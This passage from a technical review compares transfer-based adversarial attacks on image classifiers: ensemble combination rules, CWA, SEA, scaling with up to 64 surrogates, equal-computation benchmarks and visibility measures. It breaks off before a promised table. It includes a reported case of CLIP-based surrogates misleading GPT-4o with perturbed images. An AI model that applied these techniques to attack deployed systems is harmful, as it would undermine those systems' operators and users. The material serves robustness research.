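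## Experiments with several surrogates at once

With LGV and the Bayesian surrogate, the attacker attacks many versions of one network. An attacker can also download several different networks and attack them together as an ensemble, as Liu and colleagues did in their 2016 study of ImageNet. With M surrogates, the attacker needs a rule for combining the results.

### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

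An attack can average the surrogates' probabilities, their losses or their logits, which are the scores a classifier computes before converting them into probabilities. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, give formulas for all three. For an untargeted attack with equal weights they become:

probabilities: maximise −log( (1/M)·Σₖ pₖ )

logits: maximise J( (1/M)·Σₖ zₖ, y )

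losses: maximise (1/M)·Σₖ (−log pₖ)

pₖ is surrogate k's probability for the correct class, and zₖ is its list of logits. In a targeted attack, pₖ is the probability of the chosen class, and the attack minimises the loss instead of maximising it.

The choice between averaging losses and averaging probabilities matters most when the surrogates disagree. The gradient with respect to a surrogate's logit for the class in question is proportional to 1 − pₖ when losses are averaged, and to pₖ·(1 − pₖ) when probabilities are averaged. If pₖ is 0.9 for one surrogate and 0.01 for another, averaging losses makes the gradient about ten times as large for the second surrogate, while averaging probabilities makes it about nine times as large for the first.

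Suppose two surrogates assign probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9 to the same class. In an untargeted attack, where this is the true class, the first surrogate already misclassifies the image but dominates the averaged loss. Averaging probabilities works better because it directs the attack at the second surrogate, which still classifies the image correctly. In a targeted attack, where this is the target class, averaging losses works better. The second surrogate already returns the target class but dominates the averaged probability, so averaging probabilities makes little progress on the first.

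Averaging logits gives the loss the same gradient with respect to each surrogate's logits, but a network with unusually large logits can dominate the combined output. If a wrong class's logit is 20 above the correct class's in one surrogate and 4 below it in another, it is 8 above on average. The ensemble then misclassifies the image, although the second surrogate still classifies it correctly.

Cai and colleagues found that averaging losses worked best in their experiments, which mainly tested targeted attacks. This fits the calculation above, although they used a loss other than cross-entropy.

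### Making the surrogates agree

Plain averaging ignores how much the surrogates' gradients differ. SVRE (stochastic variance reduced ensemble) corrects for the differences with a technique from SVRG, an optimiser for training. It first computes the average gradient ḡ at the current image x. It then takes several inner steps, each using one randomly chosen surrogate k and the corrected gradient

∇Jₖ(x̃) − ∇Jₖ(x) + ḡ

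where x̃ is the image reached so far in the inner loop. For example, suppose surrogate k has a gradient of +0.5 for some pixel value at x, while the average is +0.1. If its gradient at x̃ is +0.45, the corrected value is +0.05. The correction removes the surrogate's usual deviation from the average and keeps the change since x. The inner loop then determines the actual step.

AdaEA (adaptive ensemble attack) adjusts each surrogate's weight during the attack according to how much it contributes. It also reduces the disparity between the surrogates' gradients.

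The common weakness attack (CWA) combines agreement between surrogates with the search for flat maxima. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, consider the point qₖ near the image where the attack on network k would work best. At the actual image x, the attack falls short of that optimum by approximately

½·(x − qₖ)ᵀHₖ(x − qₖ)

where the Hessian Hₖ measures how sharply the loss curves around qₖ. If sharpness and distance are uncorrelated, the average shortfall is at most half the average size of Hₖ times the average squared distance to qₖ. A good adversarial image should therefore lie where the loss is flat and close to every network's optimum.

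At each step, CWA with momentum:

1. moves the image by about one brightness step in the direction that weakens the attack on the averaged logits;
2. takes a small step on each surrogate in turn, starting where the previous one ended;
3. adds the total displacement to the momentum, and moves the original image in the resulting direction.

The weakening move favours flat maxima, much as RAP does, but it uses a single gradient instead of a ten-step search. In the sequence of small steps, CWA computes each surrogate's gradient after moving the image along the others' gradients, which adds a small term to the update. Chen and colleagues show that, on average, this term increases the cosine similarity between the surrogates' gradients. CWA needs 2M gradient evaluations per step, twice as many as MI on the same ensemble.

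The argument that agreement between the surrogates' gradients brings their optima closer together is weaker. The proof assumes that the gradients sum to zero, which means the sum of their pairwise dot products is at most zero, and equals zero only if every gradient is zero. CWA instead increases cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the gradients, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't fully justify it.

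### CWA against plain averaging

Chen and colleagues tested CWA against 31 target models on the 1,000 competition images, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. Their surrogates were four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-50 and the transformer XCiT-S12. They report that CWA with momentum beat MI by 30% on state-of-the-art defended models, and that CWA improved on existing methods by 40% on adversarially trained ResNets. They argue that the four ordinary networks outweigh the two robust ones in a plain average, whereas CWA makes use of all six.

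The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues found the opposite, with CWA averaging 59.7% and the plain ensemble 66.8%. These averages cover thirteen targets, but four of them (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) were also the surrogates, so success on them is not transfer. The table below separates these four from the nine unseen targets, with averages in per cent.

| Attack | Four surrogates | Four unseen transformers | Five defences | All nine unseen targets |
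|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 99.7 | 54.4 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
| SVRE | 99.6 | 54.2 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| AdaEA | 99.6 | 54.1 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| CWA | 96.8 | 39.7 | 46.0 | 43.2 |

Removing the surrogates widens CWA's deficit from seven points to nine. AdaEA leads plain averaging by less than half a point, and SVRE is slightly behind it. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that attacks which adapt the weights or regularise the gradients outperform plain averaging. The only clear improvement in their ensemble comparison comes from the Bayesian surrogate, which averages 63.0% on the nine unseen targets.

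The choice of surrogates explains much of the conflict over CWA. The review's ensemble contained no adversarially trained network and no transformer. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test using only the four ordinary ResNets, and CWA's average gain over MI on eight adversarially trained targets shrank to about two points (36.7% against 34.8%). CWA still helped against ordinary CNNs, raising success on Inception-v3 from 81.6% to 91.3%, but it lowered success on ViT-B/16 from 52.9% to 46.6%. The review's results likewise show almost no difference on its adversarially trained target (43.9% for CWA and 43.4% for the plain ensemble) and lower success on every transformer.

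The surrogates do not fully explain the difference between the two experiments, however. With the four ResNets, CWA lost only about two points on one Swin transformer, but in the review it lost 15 on another. On HGD, a defence that removes noise from the image, CWA gained eight points in one experiment and lost twenty in the other. The review's CWA also misled ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, with only 87.1% of images, compared with 99.4% for the plain ensemble. This should not happen with an attack meant to keep any surrogate from being outweighed by the others, so the implementation or settings may have contributed.

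In a third comparison, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*) also used ordinarily trained CNNs, attacking eight targets with four surrogates. With MI as the back-end, CWA averaged 73.2% and the plain ensemble 72.6%. With TI, CWA averaged 65.1% and the plain ensemble 79.0%. CWA's large advantage therefore seems to depend on having robust surrogates, or at least one that resembles the target model.

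SVRE did better in that experiment than in the review, at 79.8% with MI. But crafting the 1,000 images took 36.8 minutes, about four times as long as with CWA.

### Success with up to 64 surrogates

All these experiments used between four and six surrogates. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) increased the number from 1 to 64 in a targeted attack. They selected the surrogates at random from a pool of 64 classifiers that included ResNets, VGGs, DenseNets, EfficientNets, RegNets and vision transformers. The seven target models came from the Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt families, none of which was in the pool.

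The attack combined CWA with the frequency transformation SSM and ran for 40 steps on 100 competition images, with a budget of 8/255. The chosen classes were cat, car, ship, deer and bird. The success rate approximately followed

success rate = α·log M + C

where M is the number of surrogates. Under this law, every doubling adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 gains no more than going from one to two. Liu and colleagues found that the slope α depended on the target model's architecture, while C also varied with the attack's settings and the chosen class. Using more surrogates improved success on ordinary classifiers by over 30%. It also helped against defended models, although all the surrogates were ordinarily trained.

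The law can only describe a limited range, because success can't exceed 100%. Untargeted attacks reached that ceiling so easily that Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2/255 to see the trend. The fit is also approximate, with mean squared errors that correspond to a typical deviation of about five to six percentage points. Results with few surrogates varied widely depending on which networks were drawn.

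The theory in the paper predicts that gains level off as M grows, rather than continuing steadily with each doubling as the logarithm implies. It treats surrogates as independent draws from a population of classifiers, much like training examples, so the loss of the resulting image approaches the best achievable average loss, with a gap proportional to 1/M. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption fails, because their networks are public models trained on ImageNet. The pool contains eight RegNets and seven VGGs, for example, so 64 surrogates probably provide much less variety than 64 independent networks would. A larger random sample is also more likely to include a close relative of the target model, which could account for part of the rise.

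The optimiser matters as well. Under plain MI, success still rose with M but didn't follow the law. Liu and colleagues attribute this to gradients that increasingly cancelled one another as the number of networks grew. SVRE and CWA avoided the problem, so they may be more useful with dozens of surrogates than the four-network comparisons suggest.

Liu and colleagues attacked the multimodal model GPT-4o using 12 surrogates, all image encoders from the CLIP family, which learn to match pictures with text. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, they got GPT-4o to mention the chosen object in 89% to 99% of cases for four classes and in 52% of cases for cars.

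Forty steps on 64 surrogates require at least 2,560 gradient evaluations per image, and SSM multiplies that by the number of input copies. An attacker might prefer to use the same computation for a strong transformation or a retrained surrogate, but the scaling study didn't compare these options.

### Drawing new surrogates at every step

The selective ensemble attack (SEA) of Yang and colleagues gets much of the benefit of a large pool of surrogates without attacking every network at every step. It draws a few at random, averages their logits, takes one step and then draws again. As in DI, momentum carries earlier gradients forward, so each update also reflects networks drawn at previous steps.

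Drawing four networks from a pool of 20 at each of ten steps uses about 18 different networks on average, but each step needs only four gradient evaluations. The test used the 1,000 competition images, a budget of 16 brightness steps and eight targets, consisting of two CNNs, two transformers and four defended models. The average success rates in per cent were:

| Back-end | Same four surrogates throughout | Four drawn afresh at each step | All 20 at each step |
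|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 72.6 | 88.4 | 93.2 |
| TI | 79.0 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| VT | 85.9 | 91.9 | 96.4 |
| PGN | 92.9 | 95.9 | 97.6 |

Across eight back-ends, SEA raised the success rate by an average of 8.5 points over a fixed set of four surrogates. With MI, it closed about three quarters of the gap in success rate between four surrogates and all 20, using a fifth of the full ensemble's computation. The gain was much smaller with PGN, where the fixed set already succeeded on 92.9% of images.

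A smaller experiment shows the source of the gain more directly. An attack that used the same three surrogates throughout averaged 30.8% on four defended models. Drawing three from a pool of four raised the average to 35.1%, and using all four at every step raised it to 35.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from including the fourth network at some point, since using it at every step added only 0.1 percentage points.

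SEA with MI took 5.9 minutes and 14.1 GB of graphics memory for the 1,000 images. CWA took 9.1 minutes and 20.1 GB, and AdaEA took 88.7 minutes and 19.1 GB. Both had lower success rates than SEA, but they used only four networks in total, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule for combining gradients. SEA saves time and memory at each step of the attack, but the attacker still has to obtain and store the whole pool. Enlarging the pool beyond 20 networks brought only small gains.

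### Refining the ensemble with queries

An attacker who can query the target model could use its outputs to decide which surrogates to emphasise. TransferBench, a benchmark presented at NeurIPS 2025, covered 17 settings and found that refining an ensemble in this way adds little.

The benefit of refining an attack with queries arguably depends on how often the first attempt fails. BASES, the attack of Cai and colleagues, starts by weighting all surrogates equally. If the first image fails, it creates one image with a surrogate's weight raised and another with it lowered, queries the target model with both and keeps the better one. It then moves on to another surrogate.

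With 20 surrogates and a perturbation limit of 16 brightness steps, targeted success on VGG-19 rose from 54% at the first query to 96% within 50 queries. Untargeted attacks on the same network needed only 1.2 queries on average, so refinement could add very little. Testing only in settings where the unrefined ensemble already succeeds on most images would therefore hide the gain in harder cases.

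This reply is only partly convincing, because BASES does more than adjust the weights. It starts each new image from the previous perturbation, which adds gradient steps, and it gets up to 50 chances to succeed.

Another experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests that these extra chances matter a great deal. They refined a sequence of images against VGG-19, saved it, and tried the images one after another on six other networks that had not been used to choose the weights. Success on the transformer ViT-L/16 still rose from 18% to 63%, and success on the other five networks approached 100%. BASES would have to outperform an equal-weight ensemble with the same number of gradient steps and attempts to show that the target model's outputs improve the weights.

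## Controlled comparisons with equal computation and visibility

The BASES experiments did not include a simpler attack with the same number of gradient steps, nor do most method papers. VT, Admix and OPS all computed many times more gradients than some of the attacks they beat. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* that papers also often add a new attack to an older one and compare the combination with the older attack alone, without comparing the two attacks directly. Admix, for example, includes SI's darkened copies, so its lead over SI shows what mixing adds to scaling but not how well mixing works by itself. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that only ten of 23 attack papers directly compared the new attack with an earlier one of the same kind.

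### Equal numbers of input copies

In the later version of this evaluation, Zhao and colleagues gave five attacks the same number of input copies and reduced each to its core idea. DI resizes and pads the image, VT adds noise, and Admix mixes in other images without SI's scaling. SI draws its scale factors at random, so extra copies no longer repeat the same gradients. The settings for TI list shifts of up to two pixels instead of a blurring kernel, so its results don't show how well the blurred-gradient shortcut works. The test used 5,000 ImageNet images that four CNNs all classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

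With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ResNet-50 as the target and 20 copies for each attack, DI succeeded on 76.46% of images and VT on 68.62%. In their usual form, VT uses 20 copies but DI uses only one, which lowered DI's success rate to 65.38% and put VT about three points ahead. Chance does not explain DI's lead of almost eight points with equal copies. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their main experiments five times on 1,000 images, the standard deviations were at most 1.3 points.

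All five attacks improved as the number of copies rose from one to five to 20. Zhao and colleagues conclude that spatial changes such as resizing and shifting work better than dimming, noise or mixing. The five attacks all date from 2021 or earlier, so the test does not show whether DI would beat the newer BSR or OPS with the same number of copies. The test also used normally trained surrogates, whereas Jiang and Chen found that DI reduced transfer from an adversarially trained one.

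Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's lead to its input diversity, which they measure as the change that a transformation causes in the logit of the model's top prediction, over 5,000 images and ten runs. DI scored highest, at 0.23, and Admix lowest, at −0.035. TI (0.0017), SI (0.00039) and VT (0.000091) were close to zero. The measure is a weak explanation, although the best and worst attacks do have the highest and lowest scores. It keeps the sign of the change, so a transformation that causes large rises and falls in the logits could still score near zero. If the scores were ranked by size regardless of sign, Admix, the worst attack, would come second.

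The scores also do not predict the middle of the ranking. VT scores below both SI and TI, yet in a larger test with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it beat SI on all four undefended targets and TI on two of them. Admix's negative score supports only the narrower claim that mixing in another picture makes the model less confident in its original answer.

### Why the ranking of DI and Admix can reverse

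That larger test gave each of the five attacks five copies and 50 steps. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues also used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, but it ran ten steps with momentum. The two evaluations rank DI and Admix in opposite orders, as these success rates in per cent show:

| Attack | Equal copies: VGG-19 | Equal copies: Inception-v3 | Equal copies: ViT | Review: VGG-16 | Review: Inception-v3 | Review: ViT |
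|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 |
| TI | 96.1 | 63.0 | 34.5 | 57.9 | 38.9 | 15.3 |
| SI | 85.6 | 61.8 | 29.5 | 70.2 | 52.1 | 24.5 |
| VT | 92.5 | 67.1 | 35.9 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 |
| Admix | 83.5 | 53.4 | 26.5 | 79.9 | 67.7 | 32.5 |

Wang and colleagues give the detailed settings only in their published code. If these follow the original papers, Admix averaged 15 gradients at each step and DI used one. In the review, Admix leads DI by 5 to 11 points on these targets. DI gained 11 points from 19 extra copies in the test on Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, so a difference in the number of copies could plausibly produce the whole lead.

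Besides the number of copies, momentum and the number of steps also differ, and the standard Admix includes SI's scaling, which Zhao and colleagues removed. The review therefore compares complete attacks as an attacker might download them, while the equal-copy test compares the transformations inside them. Judging whether mixing images helps requires a test of the equal-copy kind.

Two other results from the review favour DI's transformation. DEM, which averages gradients over several strengths of resizing, reached 93.1% on VGG-16, 91.0% on Inception-v3 and 48.2% on ViT, far above Admix on all three. VT, which in its original form uses 21 gradient evaluations per step, only tied with DI on the two CNNs but did better on ViT.

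### Averaging without the claimed mechanism

An equal-copy test shows which transformation works best, but some researchers also claim that a special formula makes their attack's averaged gradients more useful. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, tested this claim for three attacks on their benchmark, TA-Bench. The same group had developed LinBP and the Bayesian surrogate, but this test included neither.

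The three attacks were VT, IR and TAIG. IR (interaction-reduced attack) adds a loss term that penalises dependence between parts of the perturbation. TAIG (transferable attack based on integrated gradients) replaces the gradient with an average of gradients along a path of scaled images, a method researchers also use to explain a network's predictions. All three compute several gradients per step on altered inputs.

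For each attack, Li and colleagues built a baseline that kept the altered inputs and the number of gradient evaluations but dropped the special formula:

| Attack | Claimed mechanism | What the baseline averages |
|---|---|---|
| VT | correcting the gradient with the "variance" from the previous step | gradients of copies with random noise |
| IR | reducing interactions within the perturbation | gradients of copies with random patches of the perturbation removed |
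| TAIG | following integrated gradients | gradients of copies with scaling and random noise |

Li and colleagues ran each attack for 100 steps, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. They used ten networks in turn as the surrogate, including CNNs, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which is neither. The test images were 5,000 photographs that all ten networks classified correctly. Every baseline was stronger than the attack it imitated, leaving the target models with lower average accuracy. The result was the same when they limited the overall size of the perturbation (its L2 norm) instead of the change to each pixel value.

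The VT result is consistent with the method's algebra. When the gradient changes little between steps, VT nearly reduces to averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image. The baseline computes that average directly at the current image instead of using a correction from the previous step.

The test therefore undermines the claim that the special formulas explain the attacks' success, but not the value of altering the inputs, which the baselines also do. It is also compatible with the flat-maxima explanation, since averaging over noisy copies, as the baselines do, is one way to look for a flat maximum. The noise may not have matched exactly, because Li and colleagues list noise of up to ε for their own augmentation, while VT's original setting allows 1.5ε. They also did not test GRA, PGN or MEF, which sample neighbours in more elaborate ways. Showing that PGN's gradient penalty adds a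 benefit, for instance, would require PGN to beat a plain average over 40 noisy copies.

TA-Bench also tests transformations without averaging. Li and colleagues limited SI to one randomly chosen copy per step, so every attack needed 100 gradient evaluations. Average target accuracy was 91.6% for plain I-FGSM, 89.3% with random noise, 88.3% with SI's scaling and 87.6% with momentum. At this small budget, none of the three changes lowered accuracy much by itself, and momentum, the easiest to implement, lowered it most.

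### The number of steps

Running every attack for ten steps favours attacks that reach their best result quickly. Zhao and colleagues plotted each attack's success against the number of steps, up to 100. MI, NI and pre-gradient PI levelled off within about ten steps, and further steps often reduced their success on target models. Other iterative attacks were still improving at ten steps, so Zhao and colleagues gave them 50 in the main experiment. Momentum attacks also peaked early with three other surrogates and on a vision transformer. The original momentum paper covered only one to ten steps, too few to show a later decline.

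Zhao and colleagues also varied how many past gradients an attack uses to look ahead, from pre-gradient PI, which uses only the latest, to NI, which uses them all. Transfer fell as they included more past gradients. After ten steps, attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 succeeded on 55.8% of images with MI, 60.4% with NI and 66.0% with pre-gradient PI. In targeted attacks, the success rates of MI and NI never reached 3%, while pre-gradient PI eventually averaged 9.4%.

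TA-Bench shows no such advantage. After 100 steps, average target accuracy was 87.6% for MI and pre-gradient PI and 87.8% for NI. The smaller budget and longer run may have reduced the differences. The look-ahead may also have been too short to have an effect, as it is when the code divides NI's gradient by the sum of its entries' magnitudes.

Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps instead of reporting a single number. Giving each attack its best number of steps is fair in one sense, but the attacks then use different amounts of computation. In their main experiment, MI used ten gradient evaluations per image and DI used 250. Another 240 steps would not have been useful for MI, but the same computation could have been used for extra input copies.

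### Preprocessing, file formats and weights

A deployed classifier usually resizes and crops an image before labelling it. Many papers that introduced attacks, including those on SI, VT and Admix, skipped this step and fed the adversarial image straight to the target model. Li and colleagues instead followed each target's official preprocessing procedure. For ResNet-50, this means resizing the image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeping the central 224 by 224, which discards about 23% of the area. Resizing also blends neighbouring pixel values, so it can weaken a finely tuned perturbation.

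For I-FGSM images from a ResNet-50 surrogate, this preprocessing raised average target accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%, so the attack's success rate fell from 13.84% to 12.21%, a relative drop of about 12%. Li and colleagues observed similar declines with other surrogates and attacks. They advise resizing images to the surrogate's normal input size without cropping, because the attacker does not know the target's preprocessing procedure.

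Saving an adversarial image can also change it. An 8-bit file stores only whole brightness levels, so if an attack with steps of 1.6 levels ends on a value such as 106.4, saving rounds it to 106. Zhao and colleagues note that the sign function helps keep images within the 8-bit set of values, but this works only if the original values are whole and the step is a whole number of levels, such as the single level in TA-Bench.

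Neither evaluation reports a separate test of rounding, but its effect is probably small at the usual budget of 16/255. Rounding moves a pixel value by at most half a level, about 3% of that budget, and such random changes largely cancel across pixels. Rounding could matter more at a budget of 2/255, where half a level is a quarter of the allowed change.

The choice of pretrained weights can matter far more than either of these details. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture but were trained differently. With plain I-FGSM, the average accuracy of 15 further target models was between 92.7% and 93.7% for all three surrogates. Li and colleagues also used self-ensemble (SE), an attack that treats the successive blocks of one transformer as several classifiers, on a stronger back-end. The average accuracy of the same 15 targets fell to 49.7% with ViT-B, 38.8% with BEiT-B and 36.4%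 with DeiT-B.

Attacks made on ResNet-50 may therefore transfer at quite different rates in two papers that use different weights. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Inception-v3 as the target and a perturbation limit of 16/255, the basic iterative attack succeeded on 43.6% of images in Zhao and colleagues' evaluation and on 17.7% in the 2026 review. The test images and the number of steps also differed, so the weights may explain only part of the gap.

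### Visibility under the same budget

The perturbation budget limits how far each pixel value may move, but not how many values reach the limit or what pattern they form. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared adversarial images with the originals using five measures:

- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) falls as the average squared pixel change grows.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.
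- ΔE is the average colour difference, calculated with a formula based on human colour perception.
- LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images.
- Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall distribution of features in two sets of images, using Inception-v3.

Higher PSNR and SSIM mean less visible changes, as do lower values of the other three metrics. The table includes RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, and the cross-domain attack (CDA), a trained perturbation generator. All attacks had a budget of 16/255, and the last column gives their success rate in per cent on DenseNet-121.

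| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | ΔE | LPIPS | FID | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.662 | 0.175 | 33.8 | 79.6 |
| MI | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.901 | 0.290 | 47.6 | 85.7 |
| DI | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.666 | 0.176 | 66.1 | 99.0 |
| VT | 27.3 | 0.693 | 0.710 | 0.200 | 51.9 | 95.4 |
| RFA | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.906 | 0.226 | 60.3 | 77.7 |
| CDA | 24.2 | 0.605 | 1.022 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 | 99.2 |

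Almost all of the 23 transfer attacks were more visible than PGD by these measures, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that better transfer may reduce stealth. DI is an exception, with a PSNR that corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 10.2 brightness levels on a 255-level scale, compared with 10.0 for PGD and 14.6 for MI. A larger perturbation therefore cannot explain DI's large gain in transfer, but it could explain some of MI's, since MI's average change is close to the limit of 16.

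DI looks much worse than PGD only on FID, which may be misleading here. FID relies on Inception-v3 features, which transferable attacks are designed to disrupt, so a high value may partly reflect the attack's success rather than its visibility. The measures also conflict for RFA, which has a low PSNR but a better SSIM than PGD. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to smooth perturbations that leave the image's structure largely intact.

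Comparing attacks at different budgets makes the unequal visibility clearer. At 8/255, DI had a PSNR of 33.4 and succeeded on 91.6% of images against DenseNet-121. This was a higher success rate than MI achieved at 16/255, with far smaller changes to the images but 25 times the computation. On Inception-v3 and ViT, MI at 16/255 still did better than DI at 8/255, by about ten percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples to judge 3,000 pairs of adversarial images. The pairs were made from ten photographs and covered every combination of 24 attacks, including PGD. For each pair, the students chose the image of higher quality or called the two similar. They rated images from trained generators lowest, and images from attacks in the same family tended to look alike. The study ranks the attacks but does not show whether someone who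 sees a single image would notice anything wrong.

Software can also recognise many of these perturbations. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to identify which of the 24 attacks had produced an image, and it was right 60.4% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. Some attacks were also recognisable from the target models' wrong labels. For example, the models labelled nearly all CDA images "harp".

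### Human judgements of single images

*SCOOTER* describes a larger human study in which people judged images one at a time, without seeing the originals. Its six attacks include Natural Color Fool (NCF), which recolours regions of a photograph using realistic colour distributions. NCF is known for strong transfer, but it has no pixel budget, so the results do not show how visible MI or DI would be at 16/255. The researchers also generated the images directly against the classifier they were testing, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so the study does not measure transfer.

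Sixty-one people who had passed checks of colour vision, comprehension and attention each rated 50 real photographs and 50 NCF images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Real photographs averaged 1.03 and NCF images −1.69. The researchers counted an attack as imperceptible only if the two averages differed by no more than 0.2, a limit they derived from their first three experiments, including this one. NCF misled the classifier on 92.2% of the images but far exceeded this limit.

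The study also gives reason for caution about automatic measures of visibility. When the researchers combined eight such measures into one score, NCF scored best of the six attacks, although people had given it the lowest ratings. The best of 15 measures that compare each image with its original rarely correlated above 0.3 with human judgements. Zhao and colleagues' measurements are therefore good evidence that perturbations differ in size and pattern, but weaker evidence about which people would notice.

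*SCOOTER* reports a follow-up test on four normally trained classifiers, in which how real an image looked to people had almost no correlation with how widely it transferred. This result does not support a general trade-off between transfer and stealth either.

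## Experiments that combine the families

The comparisons with equal computation mostly changed one thing at a time, but an attacker can combine a better surrogate, transformation and optimiser. Each affects a different part of the attack's update step, so changing one usually doesn't restrict the others. However, SGM needs a surrogate with skip connections, and a trained generator outputs its perturbation directly, so it has no update rule to improve.

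The gains from two methods may not add up when the methods are combined. A factorial design checks this by testing every combination of the options. For two changes, A and B, it takes four runs: neither change, A alone, B alone, and both. If A helps without B but hurts with it, the two interact, and a test of A alone would mislead an attacker who already uses B.

### TA-Bench's grid of optimisers and transformations

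For TA-Bench, Li and colleagues combined the optimisers with the input transformations. Each combination used either I-FGSM or PGD, at most one of MI, NI and pre-gradient PI, and any selection from DI, TI, SI, Admix, uniform noise and patch dropping. Patch dropping deletes a random half of the perturbation's patches at each step. For TI, they shifted the image by up to three pixels because this worked better than blurring the gradient.

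Li and colleagues tested the combinations on each of ten surrogates, using the other nine networks as targets, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. They applied the transformations one after another to a single copy of the image, so every combination needed 100 gradient evaluations. The figures below are target accuracy in per cent, averaged over all ten surrogates.

| Combination | Average target accuracy |
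|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 91.58 |
| MI | 87.64 |
| Noise, patch dropping, DI and TI, with MI | 42.46 |
| The same transformations with NI | 42.45 |
| The same transformations with pre-gradient PI | 42.42 |
| The same with pre-gradient PI and SI | 43.28 |
| The same with pre-gradient PI and Admix | 44.11 |

The best combination lowered accuracy by 49 points without extra gradient evaluations. Noise, SI and momentum each lowered it by less than four points when used alone, so most of the improvement must come from DI, TI and patch dropping, or from interactions between the methods.

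The choice between MI, NI and pre-gradient PI matters as little in the stack as it did without the transformations, since a difference of 0.04 points is too small to distinguish them. Momentum itself also adds little to the transformations. When Li and colleagues limited the L2 norm of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, removing momentum from the stack raised accuracy only from 55.61% to 56.09%.

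The length of the run may be one reason. Zheng and colleagues confirmed that these attacks deteriorate after about ten steps, which they attribute to gradients accumulating in the running total. With a smaller step size, running 50 steps came close to or surpassed the ten-step result. TA-Bench runs 100 steps, so it may understate how much momentum can help.

SI shows why the factorial design is useful. It slightly strengthens plain I-FGSM but weakens the best stack, raising average target accuracy by almost one percentage point. Li and colleagues suggest that scaling and patch dropping together change the image too much for the surrogate to recognise it. The effect varied widely between surrogates. Adding SI to the stack raised target accuracy from 35.70% to 42.92% with ResNet-50, but lowered it from 52.98% to 44.00% with EfficientNetV2-M, another CNN. SI helped on three of the ten surrogates,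 so the best stack depends on which surrogate the attacker has. Li and colleagues kept each method's default settings, and milder scaling might have combined better with the other methods.

### Changing the surrogate on the strong back-end

Li and colleagues then used the best stack (noise, patch dropping, DI, TI and pre-gradient PI) as a back-end for methods that change the surrogate or the loss. They tested each method with plain I-FGSM and with the stack, first on the nine original targets and then on 15 networks they had not used for tuning. The table gives average target accuracy in per cent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255. It includes the neuron attribution-based attack (NAA), which uses a feature loss.

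| Method | I-FGSM, nine targets | Stack, nine targets | I-FGSM, 15 further targets | Stack, 15 further targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified surrogate | 87.79 | 35.70 | 89.95 | 52.38 |
| SGM | 72.56 | 31.97 | 76.87 | 49.87 |
| NAA | 70.34 | 38.04 | 74.50 | 53.93 |
| LGV | 74.84 | 31.82 | 78.37 | 50.79 |
| Bayesian surrogate | 63.40 | 27.09 | 68.18 | 47.13 |
| RFA | 47.49 | 43.00 | 63.93 | 62.08 |
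| DRA | 48.55 | 51.10 | 65.76 | 68.80 |

SGM, LGV and the Bayesian surrogate strengthen the attack on both back-ends. The Bayesian surrogate lowers accuracy by about 24 percentage points with I-FGSM and by about nine with the stack. The relative reductions are similar, at 28% and 24%, so the stack makes the Bayesian surrogate much less useful only if the effect is measured in percentage points.

The choice of scale cannot explain the results for RFA and DRA, because they reverse. With I-FGSM, they are the two strongest methods by a wide margin, but with the stack, both leave the nine targets more accurate than the unmodified surrogate does. RFA still benefits somewhat from the stack, while DRA becomes weaker than it was with plain I-FGSM. An attacker who chose DRA based on the I-FGSM results and then added the strongest back-end would leave the targets 51.10% accurate, compared with 27.09%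 for the Bayesian surrogate.

The Bayesian surrogate's results call for some caution because the benchmark group developed it. However, the group also developed LinBP, which gained nothing over the unmodified ResNet-50 with the stack on the 15 further targets (52.97% against 52.38%). Zheng and colleagues, who had no part in developing the Bayesian surrogate, rank it above DRA for targeted attacks under both pixel and L2 limits and for untargeted attacks under an L2 limit, but they found DRA stronger for untargeted attacks under a pixel limit.

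### Why DRA loses its lead

In the 2026 review, Wang and colleagues place DRA first among model-related attacks, with an average success rate of 86.4%, and LL2S second at 75.6%. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255, ten steps and MI, whereas TA-Bench's main experiment used 8/255, 100 steps and the stack.

The choice of targets probably doesn't explain the different results. DRA's reversal in TA-Bench also appeared on the 15 further networks. In the review, DRA's lead doesn't depend on defended models. It averaged 88.2% on the seven undefended targets other than its surrogate, compared with 80.9% for AWT, the next best method using ResNet-50.

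The budget explains much more. Li and colleagues repeated their test at 16/255, with these average target accuracies in per cent:

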